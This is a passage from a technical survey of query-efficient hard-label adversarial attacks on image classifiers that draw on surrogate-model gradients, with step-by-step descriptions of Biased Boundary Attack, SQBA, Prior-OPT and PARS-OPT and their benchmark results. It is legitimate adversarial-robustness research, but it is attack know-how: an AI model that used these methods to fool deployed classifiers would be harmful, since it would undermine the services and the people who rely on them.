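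Finding the first direction is the main obstacle. With one reference picture, GuidedRay found a usable direction for 42% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries, and the successful searches took about 1,100 queries on average. HopSkipJump avoids this problem because it can start from the reference picture itself.

Yuan and colleagues report that 47.2% of ImageNet directions made from unaltered reference pictures pass the one-query test, but that only 10.1% reached the target class in their scan. These figures are hard to reconcile, because any direction that passes the test has reached the target class, so the scan should have found at least 47.2%. The scan kept pixel values within the valid range and the test's formula doesn't, which might explain part of the gap. The success rates at fixed numbers of queries are safer to rely on.

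For untargeted attacks, GuidedRay gets its directions by adding noise to the original image, and its advantage over RayS nearly disappears. On ImageNet, both methods succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries. Yuan and colleagues didn't include attacks that use surrogates in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether a transferred perturbation would be a better starting point.

### Tilting the random steps

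In the Biased Boundary Attack, Brunner and colleagues kept the outline of the Boundary Attack but changed how the attacker chooses sideways steps. The original method uses noise with no preferred direction. Theirs makes promising steps more likely:

1. **Draw smooth noise.** Generate a Perlin pattern and remove the part that points towards or away from the original image.
2. **Apply a mask.** Multiply the noise at each pixel by the current difference between the adversarial image and the original, then rescale the result to length 1.
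3. **Compute the surrogate's gradient.** Move a short way towards the original, so that the gradient comes from a point outside the adversarial region. Then remove the part that points towards or away from the original, as in step 1, and scale the rest to length 1.
4. **Mix the two.** Use (1 − w) × noise + w × gradient as the direction of the sideways step, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

The attacker then queries the result and moves inwards as before.

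The mask is useful when the starting picture and the original have similar backgrounds, because the background then needs little change and the attacker would have to undo any distortion added there.

With w = 0, the surrogate has no effect. With w = 1, each sideways step is the same as a PGD step on the surrogate, and the search loses its randomness. Brunner and colleagues recommend a larger w when perturbations transfer well, and found that values up to 0.5 generally worked.

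They tested each change separately in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with 1,000 images and Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if it brought the ℓ2 distance below 25.89, a looser limit than the usual 16.4 for images of this size.

| Changes to the Boundary Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
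| Surrogate only | 6% | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Smooth noise only | 8% | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 69% | 85% |

The smooth noise and the mask account for nearly all the improvement, and neither needs a second model. Adding the surrogate to them lowered the success rate by 3 points after 10,000 queries but raised it by 5 points after 15,000. The median number of queries until success fell only slightly, from 5,485 to 5,432.

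Brunner and colleagues think their surrogate was too weak. Perturbations computed on it with PGD fooled Inception-v3 on only 9% of images, but its gradient still helped. When they tried to get one image of a cello classified as a black stork, using the surrogate without the other two changes made the result worse.

The surrogate helped much more in the contest's targeted track, where the images were only 64 by 64 pixels. After 1,000 queries, the median ℓ2 distance was 20.2 for the unmodified Boundary Attack, 15.1 with smooth noise, and 9.5 with smooth noise and surrogate gradients at w = 0.5. The attack came second in that track. Brunner and colleagues suggest that their choice of surrogates made the difference.

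Even so, the surrogate's gradient doesn't make up for an inefficient search. In Ma and colleagues' untargeted tests on ViT, the Biased Boundary Attack had a mean distortion of 9.6 after 10,000 queries with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and 8.6 with ConViT, another transformer. HopSkipJump, which uses failed steps as well as successful ones, reached 5.6 without a surrogate.

### Surrogate first, labels later

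*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) presents the Small-Query Black-Box Attack (SQBA), which combines surrogate gradients with HopSkipJump. SQBA starts with the sign of the surrogate's gradient at the original image and uses binary search to find the boundary in that direction. It then improves the image in two phases.

In the first phase, the attacker computes surrogate gradients at several points on the line between the original image and an adversarial one. They try small steps along these gradients and choose the one that stays adversarial and ends closest to the original. The points are all at least a fifth of the way from the original to the adversarial image, because nearer the original the gradient runs mostly along the line and gives little information about which sideways step to take.

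The second phase begins when the surrogate's directions allow only very short steps. The attacker then stops using the surrogate and estimates directions as in HopSkipJump, but with about 10√t random points in round t, a tenth of HopSkipJump's number. The attacker uses fewer points because the search is already close to a good solution. The surrogate's weight drops from 1 in the first phase to 0 in the second.

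Park and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates at a single perturbation limit.

| Attack | Surrogate | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 1.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 60.5% |
| Biased Boundary Attack | GoogLeNet | 3.0% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 30.3% |
| SQBA | GoogLeNet | 28.1% | 40.4% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
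| SQBA | MobileNet-V2 | 38.4% | 52.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% |

The lead at 100 queries comes mostly from the surrogate start. At that point, an attacker using HopSkipJump has barely finished estimating the first direction. A comparison with HopSkipJump from the same surrogate start would be fairer and would show how much the later surrogate steps add.

SQBA's lead shrinks over longer runs, much as the transferred start's does. On ViT, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Ma and colleagues found that SQBA's mean distortion was 14.0 after 2,000 queries, compared with 19.4 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, SQBA was at 5.2 and HopSkipJump at 5.6, while Sign-OPT had reached 4.6 without a surrogate. SQBA is therefore most useful to an attacker who can send only a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

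The Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA), from 2023, also combines transfer with a hard-label search. Ma and colleagues group it with SQBA and the Biased Boundary Attack because all three set the surrogate's weight by trial and error. CISA ranks first among the hard-label attacks in BlackboxBench, which suggests that a weight chosen this way can work well. But the benchmark compares complete attacks, so its ranking doesn't show how much of CISA's lead comes from the surrogate.

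### What a preset weight risks

The weight w matters because the attacker doesn't know how good the surrogate's gradient is for a given image. Suppose the current image lies on a flat boundary and sideways steps have only two axes. Moving right leads into the adversarial region, moving left leads out of it, and moving up or down follows the boundary. A step succeeds if it moves right at all.

Let w = 0.5. A good surrogate gives the direction (0.87, 0.50), which is 30 degrees away from the best direction, (1, 0). The random noise is (−0.50, 0.87), which would fail by itself. The average of the two is about (0.18, 0.68), so the step succeeds.

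Now suppose the surrogate gives (−0.87, 0.50), which is 150 degrees from the best direction, and the noise is (0.50, 0.87). The noise would succeed by itself, but the average of the two is (−0.18, 0.68), so the step fails and the attacker wastes a query.

If the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, the share of successful steps depends on w and the surrogate's error as follows.

| Weight w | Gradient off by 30° | Gradient off by 90° | Gradient off by 150° |
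|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A large weight on the surrogate helps the search a lot if the surrogate is good, but can stop it if the surrogate is bad. A small weight avoids this risk but gains little from a good surrogate. The best weight therefore depends on how good the surrogate is, which can vary from image to image.

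Much smaller errors matter in a real image. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has an alignment of about ±0.0026 with the best one. If w = 0.5 and the surrogate's gradient has an alignment of 0.01, its contribution outweighs the noise. Nearly every step then succeeds on a flat boundary, whereas nearly every step fails at an alignment of −0.01. Smooth noise and curved boundaries make this change less abrupt, which may be why the surrogate had a modest effect on Inception-v3.

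A surrogate gradient at right angles to the best direction also makes the search less efficient. With w = 0.5, the noise component is only about 71% as long as the full step, because the noise and the gradient are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions. The gradient component doesn't help, so each successful step goes less deep into the adversarial region.

The attacker can tell from the victim's labels whether the surrogate is good or bad. In the two-dimensional example, a good surrogate gives about 17 successes in 20 steps at w = 0.5, and a bad one gives about 3. An attacker who counts successes can raise or lower w, or reverse the surrogate's gradient, which turns a direction that is off by 150 degrees into one that is off by 30.

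## Measuring how far to trust the surrogate's gradient

An attacker using the Biased Boundary Attack or SQBA decides in advance how much weight to give the surrogate's gradient. In a ray search, the attacker can instead test the gradient by turning the ray slightly in the direction it indicates and measuring the new distance to the victim's boundary. If the boundary is much closer, they give the surrogate a large weight. If it is further away, they turn the ray the other way, and if the distance has hardly changed, they rely on random directions. Ma and colleagues built Prior-OPT around this measurement.

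### Getting a gradient out of a binary search

The attacker first needs a direction from the surrogate, ideally the gradient of the surrogate's own ray distance, written ĝ(θ) to distinguish it from the victim's g(θ). But the attacker finds ĝ(θ) by binary search, which is a series of yes-or-no comparisons. The usual software for computing gradients can't differentiate these comparisons because it works backwards through smooth arithmetic.

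Ma and colleagues replace ĝ with a function that the software can differentiate. Let h(θ, λ) be the surrogate's margin at the point x + λ·θ/‖θ‖, which lies at distance λ along the ray. The margin is zero at the boundary, so

h(θ, ĝ(θ)) = 0

for every direction θ that reaches it. When the attacker turns θ slightly, the margin changes for two reasons. The ray points somewhere new, and the boundary lies at a new distance. The two changes must cancel, because the margin at the boundary is still zero. Writing λ₀ for the current value of ĝ(θ), this gives

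∇ĝ(θ) = −∇h(θ, λ₀) / (∂h/∂λ),

where ∇h is the gradient with respect to θ while λ stays at λ₀.

The denominator is a single number, the rate at which the margin changes along the ray. It is normally negative at the boundary because the margin is falling through zero there. The two gradients therefore point the same way, and the attacker can skip the division because they only need the direction. They run one binary search on the surrogate, hold the distance fixed, and differentiate the margin at that point, all without querying the victim.

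Suppose the surrogate is the two-value model from earlier, with a margin of 10 minus the sum of the values. Along the ray θ = (1, 0), the boundary is 10 units away. Turning the ray to (1, 0.01) while keeping the distance at 10 moves the point to about (10.0, 0.1), and the margin falls from 0 to about −0.1. Moving one unit outwards lowers the margin by 1. By the formula, the boundary should be about 0.1 units closer along the new ray. Its exact distance is 9.90.

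The attacker has to use the surrogate's boundary, not the victim's. If the surrogate's label changes after 6 units and the victim's after 10, a point at 10 units may be deep inside the surrogate's wrong class, where the surrogate's margin can slope in a different direction.

In a targeted attack, a ray that reaches the target class on the victim may never reach it on the surrogate, in which case ĝ(θ) is infinite and has no gradient. Ma and colleagues then choose a substitute target. They check the surrogate's label one unit beyond the victim's boundary and, if it is a wrong class, use the margin for that class. If the surrogate still gives the original label there, they use the first wrong class they find along the ray, up to a distance of 200. An attacker who wants the victim to classify an image as "fox" may therefore be using a gradient that leads towards "dog" on the surrogate.

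### One binary search per surrogate

The attacker now has s surrogate gradients, one from each surrogate, and adds random directions to make q in total. The slope of g along a direction is how fast the victim's boundary moves away as the ray turns that way. If the attacker knew the slope along each direction, they could estimate the true gradient by making the directions perpendicular to one another, multiplying each by its slope, and adding the results. No other combination of these directions is better aligned with the true gradient.

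Each slope takes a binary search, however, and a search takes tens of queries. At 20 queries each, 200 slopes would take 4,000 queries for a single gradient estimate. Cheng and colleagues avoided this cost in Sign-OPT by using only the signs. Prior-OPT uses signs for the random directions and binary searches for the surrogates:

1. **Make the directions perpendicular.** Start with the surrogate gradients. From each direction, subtract the parts that point along earlier ones, and scale what remains to length 1. Two surrogates that give nearly the same gradient then don't count twice.
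2. **Combine the random directions.** Use one query per direction to find the sign of its slope, multiply each direction by its sign, add them all up, and scale the sum to length 1. Call this combined direction v.
3. **Measure the slopes.** For each surrogate direction p, find g(θ + σp) by binary search, where σ is small. The slope is (g(θ + σp) − g(θ))/σ. Do the same for v.
4. **Add up.** Multiply each surrogate direction and v by its slope, and add the results.

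The attacker then moves θ against this estimate, trying several step sizes as in Sign-OPT.

Using only signs loses little accuracy for the random directions. But a surrogate direction might be far better than a random one or no better, so it is worth using extra queries to find out.

Prior-Sign-OPT, which Ma and colleagues present alongside Prior-OPT, leaves out the binary searches in step 3. The attacker finds only the sign of the slope along each surrogate direction and gives that direction the same weight as one random direction. This takes fewer queries, but it can underuse a good surrogate. Suppose an image has only four values, and the slopes along three random directions are 1, −1 and 2. The table shows the alignment of each estimate with the true gradient for three surrogates.

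| Slope along the surrogate direction | Surrogate alone | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| −6 | −0.93 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

In the first row, Prior-Sign-OPT makes a nearly correct surrogate gradient less accurate by adding three weaker directions at full weight. In the third row, the surrogate gradient points almost exactly the wrong way, but both methods reverse it and do as well as in the first row.

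Using surrogates also adds computing time. On a V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017, an attack on ResNet-101 with 10,000 queries took 112 seconds per image with Sign-OPT, 240 with Prior-Sign-OPT and 342 with Prior-OPT.

### What a surrogate direction is worth

Ma and colleagues derived the average squared alignment of the Prior-OPT estimate. For one surrogate whose direction has alignment a with the true gradient, it is

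a² + (1 − a²) × (2(q − 2)/π + 1)/(d − 1).

The first term is the share of the gradient that the surrogate direction captures, and the second is the share that the random signs add from the remainder. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d = 150,528. With q = 200 and a = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.0008. The root-mean-square alignment is the square root of their sum, about 0.104.

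With 200 random directions and no surrogate, Sign-OPT's gradient estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.029 with the true gradient. To reach 0.104, it would need about 2,560 directions, at one query each, for every estimate. A surrogate gradient that is more than 84 degrees off can therefore replace over 2,000 queries per round.

With the same surrogate, Prior-Sign-OPT reaches an alignment of only 0.036, which Sign-OPT could match with about 300 directions. Most of the surrogate's advantage disappears because its direction is one of 200 that are weighted equally. An attacker who followed only the surrogate's gradient would have an alignment of 0.1.

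On small images, a very good surrogate can make Prior-Sign-OPT worse than having no surrogate. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, Ma and colleagues calculate that one surrogate helps if its alignment with the true gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.611, and hurts above that range. With a perfect surrogate, the estimated gradient would have an alignment of 1/√200, or about 0.07, whereas Sign-OPT reaches 0.20 without one. This is because the random directions, once made perpendicular to a perfect surrogate gradient, contain only error. On the larger image with q = 200, a perfect surrogate still helps, because 0.07 is better than the 0.029 that Sign-OPT reaches there.

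The theory also predicts that Prior-OPT with one surrogate improves on Sign-OPT if a² is above a threshold of about 2/(πd). For the larger image, this means an alignment above 0.002, which is the average size of a random direction's alignment. The surrogate's direction replaces one random direction, so it only has to be better aligned than that direction.

This comparison counts directions but leaves out the queries used in binary searches. With one surrogate, Prior-OPT needs 199 queries for signs and two binary searches, one along the surrogate direction and one along v. At 20 queries per search, the total is 239. With the same total, an attacker using Sign-OPT could try 39 more random directions. To match that, the surrogate needs an alignment of about 0.013, roughly six times the theoretical figure.

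Even 0.013 is a low threshold, but we don't know how often surrogates exceed it. The attack doesn't require the value of a, and Ma and colleagues treat it as given in their theory, so the value of 0.1 used here is only an illustration. The formulas also apply to a single gradient estimate, and the surrogate's alignment may change over a whole search.

### Adding momentum

Prior-OPT improves each estimate, but the attacker still discards it after one step. Keeping old estimates could help. If the true gradient stayed the same, adding ten Sign-OPT estimates with an alignment of 0.029 each would give an alignment of about 0.09. The useful parts point the same way, so their sum is ten times as long as one of them, while the errors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their sum is only about √10 times as long as one error.

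In ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, the attacker keeps two directions. One is the current ray, θ, and the other is m, which accumulates past steps. Each round has three parts:

1. **Look ahead.** Mix the two directions into (1 − c)·θ + c·m, where c is a weight between 0 and 1.
2. **Estimate the gradient there.** Combine the random directions by their signs and measure the slope along the result with a binary search.
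3. **Take two steps.** Move from the mixed direction to get the new θ, and move m separately using a scaled-up copy of the same estimate.

In the two-value example, suppose θ = (1, 0.5), m = (1, 0.9) and c = 0.25. The mixed direction is (1, 0.6), and the distance along it is 7.29, compared with 7.45 along θ. The attacker therefore estimates the gradient at a point the search was already moving toward.

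The scaling in step 3 corrects for how little of the gradient each estimate captures. With d = 150,528 and q = 200, the average estimate contains only about 1/1,180 of the true gradient, so the attacker multiplies each estimate by 1,180 to make it right on average, which multiplies the errors too. The step size for m offsets this factor, but the step size grows from round to round, so m moves further and further compared with θ.

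PARS-OPT adds surrogate directions to ARS-OPT the same way Prior-OPT adds them to Sign-OPT. The attacker measures the slope along each surrogate direction and doesn't scale it up for m, since only the random part needs that correction. The attacker also estimates how much of the gradient the surrogates capture and adjusts the mixing weight and the steps of m to match, which takes extra queries.

Xu and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate for this kind of search. After T rounds, the gap between the current distance and the shortest possible one is at most proportional to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Going from 10 rounds to 100 lowers their bound by a factor of 100 and Sign-OPT's by a factor of 5.

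However, the proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that the ray distance is smooth and convex. A function is convex if its value halfway between two inputs is never higher than the average of its values at those inputs. The ray distance in the two-value example isn't convex, even though the boundary is flat and there is only one best direction. It is 10 for θ = (10, 0) and 7.07 for θ = (1, 1), which average 8.5, but it is 9.2 at the midpoint, (5.5, 0.5). This is because the ray distance depends only on the direction of θ, and the midpoint's direction is closer to that of the longer vector. On a real classifier, there may also be several good directions with worse ones between them.

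Even if the ray distance were convex, the guarantee would be too weak to be useful here. With the same d and q and no surrogate, the formula doesn't guarantee that the gap is halved until at least round 2,360, after roughly half a million queries. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 reduces this to about 660 rounds, still far more than an attacker can run with 10,000 queries. The evidence for momentum therefore has to come from experiments.

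### Results on Inception-v4

Xu and colleagues ran all of these methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v4 as the victim and Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception as the surrogates. Some of the attacks draw their random directions from a small subspace, which for ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT is a 56 by 56 grid. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions, and the usual budget for images of this size is 16.4.

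| Attack | Surrogates | Small subspace | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 2,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | no | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | no | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| QEBA | 0 | yes | 16.5 | 3.7 | 58.3 | 9.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | yes | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 2 | no | 37.1 | 4.2 | 49.4 | 10.8 |
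| Prior-OPT | 2 | no | 13.4 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 18.0 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | no | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | yes | 20.5 | 3.5 | 55.3 | 8.3 |

In untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two surrogates had the lowest mean of any attack tested, 9.9 against 48.2 for Sign-OPT. But QEBA, which is HopSkipJump with a smaller subspace, achieved more than four-fifths of that reduction without a surrogate. Comparing a new surrogate method only with Sign-OPT therefore makes the surrogates look more valuable than they are. With only one surrogate, Inception-ResNet-v2, Prior-OPT averaged 18.1 after 2,000 queries, slightly worse than QEBA.

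Measuring the slope helps in untargeted attacks. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the only surrogate and a random start, Ma and colleagues found that Prior-OPT brought 63.4% of images within the distortion budget in 2,000 queries, compared with 16.6% for Prior-Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, both methods had success rates above 96%.

They also compared Prior-OPT with the two older attacks that use a preset weight, SQBA and the Biased Boundary Attack, starting all three from an adversarial example made on the same surrogate. After 1,000 queries, Prior-OPT and SQBA had similar mean distortions, 22.9 and 22.7. After 2,000, Prior-OPT was at 12.2, SQBA at 16.9 and the Biased Boundary Attack at 20.4. The attacks differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to measuring the weight. The Biased Boundary Attack was also at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues switched off its smooth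 noise and its mask, which had produced most of its gains in its inventors' tests.

Momentum has a less consistent effect. Without surrogates or a subspace, ARS-OPT is barely ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 untargeted queries and slightly behind after 10,000. In targeted attacks, momentum makes no difference at first, but after 20,000 queries the mean is 12.7 with it and 16.3 without. With two surrogates, it helps early in untargeted attacks and late in targeted ones. Momentum is therefore useful, but less generally than the convergence rates might suggest.

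The last row of the table shows that adding the small subspace to PARS-OPT raises its untargeted distortion after 2,000 queries from 9.9 to 20.5, although the same subspace nearly halves the distortion of ARS-OPT. The description of the method doesn't explain why the combination does worse, since the subspace limits only the random directions and does not change the surrogates' gradients. Differences in step size might be responsible.

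### Why surrogates help early and can hinder later

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT with two surrogates is well ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries but behind it after 20,000. The small-subspace versions of ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT show the same reversal in a more controlled comparison, since the surrogates are the only planned difference between them. Their mean distortions in targeted attacks were as follows.

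| Queries | ARS-OPT, no surrogate | PARS-OPT, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 59.2 | 55.3 |
| 6,000 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| 15,000 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| 20,000 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The most likely reason is that the search gradually uses up the improvements that the surrogate's gradient can predict. At first, the ray is far from the best direction on both networks, and many of the same changes shorten the distance on both. The attacker makes those changes first because they have the steepest slopes. After that, the surrogate shares little of the victim's remaining gradient, so the two gradients become less aligned.

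An experiment by Ma and colleagues fits this explanation. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, a vision transformer, they removed all the random directions and let the attacker move only along surrogate gradients. The table shows mean distortions for the version that uses signs, with ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
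| Surrogate gradients only | 41.5 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Sign-OPT, random directions only | 53.0 | 42.0 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, both | 51.5 | 39.5 | 25.1 | 11.4 |

Using the surrogate gradients alone gave the best results at 1,000 queries but made almost no progress after 2,000. The search had reached a ray that no small step along those gradients could improve. A version that measured the slopes also stalled. Random directions make slower but continued progress, because almost any of them has some small alignment with the victim's gradient.

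When Ma and colleagues varied q, the number of random directions, in untargeted attacks with Prior-OPT, small values worked better early in the attack and worse late. This also supports this account. The surrogates supply most of the useful direction early on, so the attacker needs few random ones, but later the attacker has to rely mostly on random directions and needs more of them.

This explains why the surrogates stop helping, but not why they can make the search worse. Part of the reason is that the attacker still spends tens of queries per surrogate in each round measuring slopes that are now close to zero. Ma and colleagues suggest this as a reason why Prior-Sign-OPT overtakes Prior-OPT in targeted attacks, though they didn't test it.

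Prior-OPT's extra queries per round are too few to account for the difference on Inception-v4. In each round with two surrogates, Prior-OPT uses 198 queries for signs plus three binary searches, or about 258 queries in total if each search takes 20. Prior-Sign-OPT uses 200. Prior-OPT needed 20,000 queries to reach a mean of 18.0, while Prior-Sign-OPT needed about 9,000. For the extra queries alone to explain that gap, each binary search would have to take about 80.

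Prior-OPT probably also gets stuck. When a surrogate direction has a much steeper slope than the random ones, it dominates the step, so the attacker keeps moving towards a ray that suits both networks. The attacker may then struggle to reach a better ray that suits only the victim. In Prior-Sign-OPT, the random directions always make up most of the step, which lets the search explore more widely.

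PARS-OPT provides some support for this. For θ, its attacker combines signs and slopes as in Prior-OPT, and with the same two surrogates it reached 12.3 after 20,000 targeted queries, compared with 18.0 for Prior-OPT. Momentum can carry a search past a ray where an ordinary search would stop, and Xu and colleagues credit the look-ahead step with reducing the risk of local minima. If the surrogates' gradients were useless by then, momentum should have helped less.

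The substitute target class may add to the problem. Once the victim's boundary is close to the original image, the surrogate may no longer assign the target label to any image nearby. The attacker then follows a gradient towards some other class. This can't happen in an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, and the surrogates still gave PARS-OPT a slight lead in that setting after 10,000 queries. Nobody seems to have tested whether substitute targets contribute to the problem, which would only require recording how often the attacker needs one.

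An attacker could drop a surrogate once its measured slope is no steeper than a random direction's. The attacker already has the slopes, and dropping the surrogate would save the binary searches. SQBA does something similar when it switches from surrogate gradients to random points.

How much the reversal matters depends on where the attacker stops. In the comparison with the small subspace, both mean distortions fell below the budget of 16.4 between 8,000 and 10,000 queries, just before the surrogates began to hinder the search. Two surrogates therefore made almost no difference to the number of queries a targeted attacker needed to meet that budget on Inception-v4.

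## When the surrogate and the victim differ

A surrogate is useful if changes that move an image towards the surrogate's decision boundary also move it towards the victim's. Suya and colleagues write that a transfer attack succeeds when the two models have similar boundaries in the places that matter and the attacker finds perturbations that generalise. Attackers can't compare the boundaries directly, so they choose surrogates based on what they know or guess about the victim's architecture, training data, classes and defences.

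### Architecture

Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a Swin Transformer that classifies ImageNet images. After 10,000 queries, the mean ℓ2 distortion was 9.9 for Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, and 9.6 for Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as its surrogate. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate lowered Prior-OPT's distortion to 4.9. ConViT is a transformer like Swin, while ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.

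Adding ConViT gave the attacker both a second surrogate and one that matched the victim better. A run with ConViT alone, which separates the two effects, had a mean of 5.6, so ConViT accounts for most of the improvement and using both surrogates accounts for the last 0.7. The success rates follow the same pattern, at 74.7% with no surrogate, 73.0% with ResNet-50, 91.8% with ConViT and 94.5% with both.

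In a longer experiment, Ma and colleagues added surrogates one at a time. The table shows the surrogate added at each step and the mean distortion after 10,000 untargeted queries. The first row is Sign-OPT and the others are Prior-OPT.

| Surrogates | Added for ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 | Added for Swin and GC ViT | Swin | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 4.8 | | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| 1 | ResNet-50 | 2.2 | ResNet-50 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
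| 2 | SENet-154 | 2.0 | ConViT | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | ResNeXt-101 | 1.7 | CrossViT | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | VGG-13 | 1.6 | MaxViT | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | SqueezeNet | 1.6 | ViT | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Against ResNet-101, the first surrogate, ResNet-50, brings 82% of the total improvement. It is a shallower version of the same design. Against Swin, ResNet-50 brings only 4% and ConViT brings 65%. Against GC ViT, MaxViT lowers the distortion by a third even though it is added fourth, while ViT, added fifth, lowers it by less than 1%. The gains therefore depend much more on which network the attacker adds than on how many they already have.

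The formula for Prior-OPT's accuracy explains why using more surrogates still helps a little. Once the surrogate directions are perpendicular, their squared alignments with the true gradient add up. Five surrogates with an alignment of 0.1 each give a combined alignment of √0.05, or about 0.22. It would take nine of them to match a single surrogate with an alignment of 0.3. An extra surrogate also contributes only the part of its gradient that the earlier ones lack, which is probably why the last rows of the table change so little. Attacking Swin with five convolutional surrogates would better isolate the effect of the number of surrogates.

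Each surrogate also requires a binary search in every round. If a search takes 20 queries, a round takes 277 queries with three surrogates and 315 with five. After only 1,000 queries, three surrogates gave a slightly lower mean than five on all three victims (36.6 against 37.7 on Swin, for example).

Measuring the slope along a surrogate's direction only partly protects the attacker from a poor surrogate. When the victim was ViT, Prior-OPT finished at 5.2 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, worse than Sign-OPT's 4.6, but reached 3.8 with ConViT. When the victim was Swin, SQBA did better than Prior-OPT with the same ResNet-50 surrogate (7.6 against 9.6), perhaps because SQBA stops using the surrogate partway through the attack.

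In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Swin, the mean distortion was 0.198 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 0.128 with no surrogate and 0.120 with ResNet-50 and ConViT together. The mismatch in architecture may not be the only cause of the higher distortion with ResNet-50, because Prior-OPT seems to have a separate weakness in long ℓ∞ attacks. On SENet-154, which is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 also produced a higher distortion than Sign-OPT under ℓ∞ (0.094 against 0.067), although the surrogate clearly helped under ℓ2.

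How much a poor surrogate helps also depends on the rest of the search method. Xu and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was useful against Swin when they combined it with momentum. After 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack, ARS-OPT had a mean of 7.2 without a surrogate, and PARS-OPT had a mean of 5.0 with ResNet-50. But ARS-OPT reached 4.0 without a surrogate when it drew its random directions from a small subspace, and adding both surrogates to this version lowered the mean only to 3.9. The two surrogates save more queries early on. After 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT with both surrogates and no subspace had a mean of 12.7, while ARS-OPT with the subspace had a mean of 23.0.

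### A victim trained on other data

Swin and its surrogates are all ImageNet classifiers. The surrogates used against CLIP were also ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but CLIP itself learned to match millions of pictures from the internet to their captions. To use it as a classifier, Ma and colleagues wrote a text prompt for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and CLIP picked the prompt that best fit the picture. They attacked the ViT-L/14 version, which processes pictures with a large vision transformer.

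The table shows success rates after 10,000 untargeted queries. Momentum is the only planned difference between the two columns.

| Surrogates | Without momentum (Sign-OPT, Prior-OPT) | With momentum (ARS-OPT, PARS-OPT) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.4% | 65.8% |
| ConViT | 58.9% | 69.1% |
| Both | 73.4% | 78.8% |

Success rises from 19.4% for Sign-OPT to 78.8% for PARS-OPT with two surrogates, partly because of momentum. Adding momentum first raises success by 11 percentage points, and adding the surrogates then raises it by another 48. In the reverse order, the surrogates add 54 points and momentum adds 5. Ma and colleagues reached 89.8% with five surrogates and no momentum.

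A surrogate can therefore be very useful without sharing the victim's training data or method. ResNet-50 seems to have helped more against CLIP than against Swin. After 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 had a mean distortion 45% lower than Sign-OPT's on CLIP and 26% lower on Swin. Sign-OPT's means were similar on the two victims, 49.4 and 53.4. Training on the same dataset evidently doesn't make two models' gradients similar if their architectures differ enough.

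The CLIP experiment still gave the attacker two advantages. Ma and colleagues gave the victim the same thousand classes as the surrogates. They also used only pictures that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may favour pictures that these models interpret in similar ways. An attacker targeting a commercial service with its own categories would have neither advantage.

### Shared images and shared classes

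Most research on transfer gives the attacker a surrogate whose class labels and training data overlap with the victim's. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier methods. The labels overlapped in every evaluation of these methods, and the training data overlapped in nearly all of them.

To measure how much this matters, Jalwana and colleagues built surrogates from scratch:

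1. **Collect new images.** They downloaded about two million pictures from Flickr and Google for ImageNet's class names. They then chose 25 classes and removed unsuitable pictures by hand, which was about a quarter of them.
2. **Train surrogates.** They trained several kinds of network to distinguish 2, 14 or 25 classes, using about 1,000 pictures per class. Ten of the 25 classes don't exist in the victims.
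3. **Train a generator.** They trained another network to turn random noise into perturbations that fool a group of surrogates on many pictures at once.
4. **Test on ImageNet networks.** They added the perturbations to pictures and measured how far the accuracy of ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2 fell.

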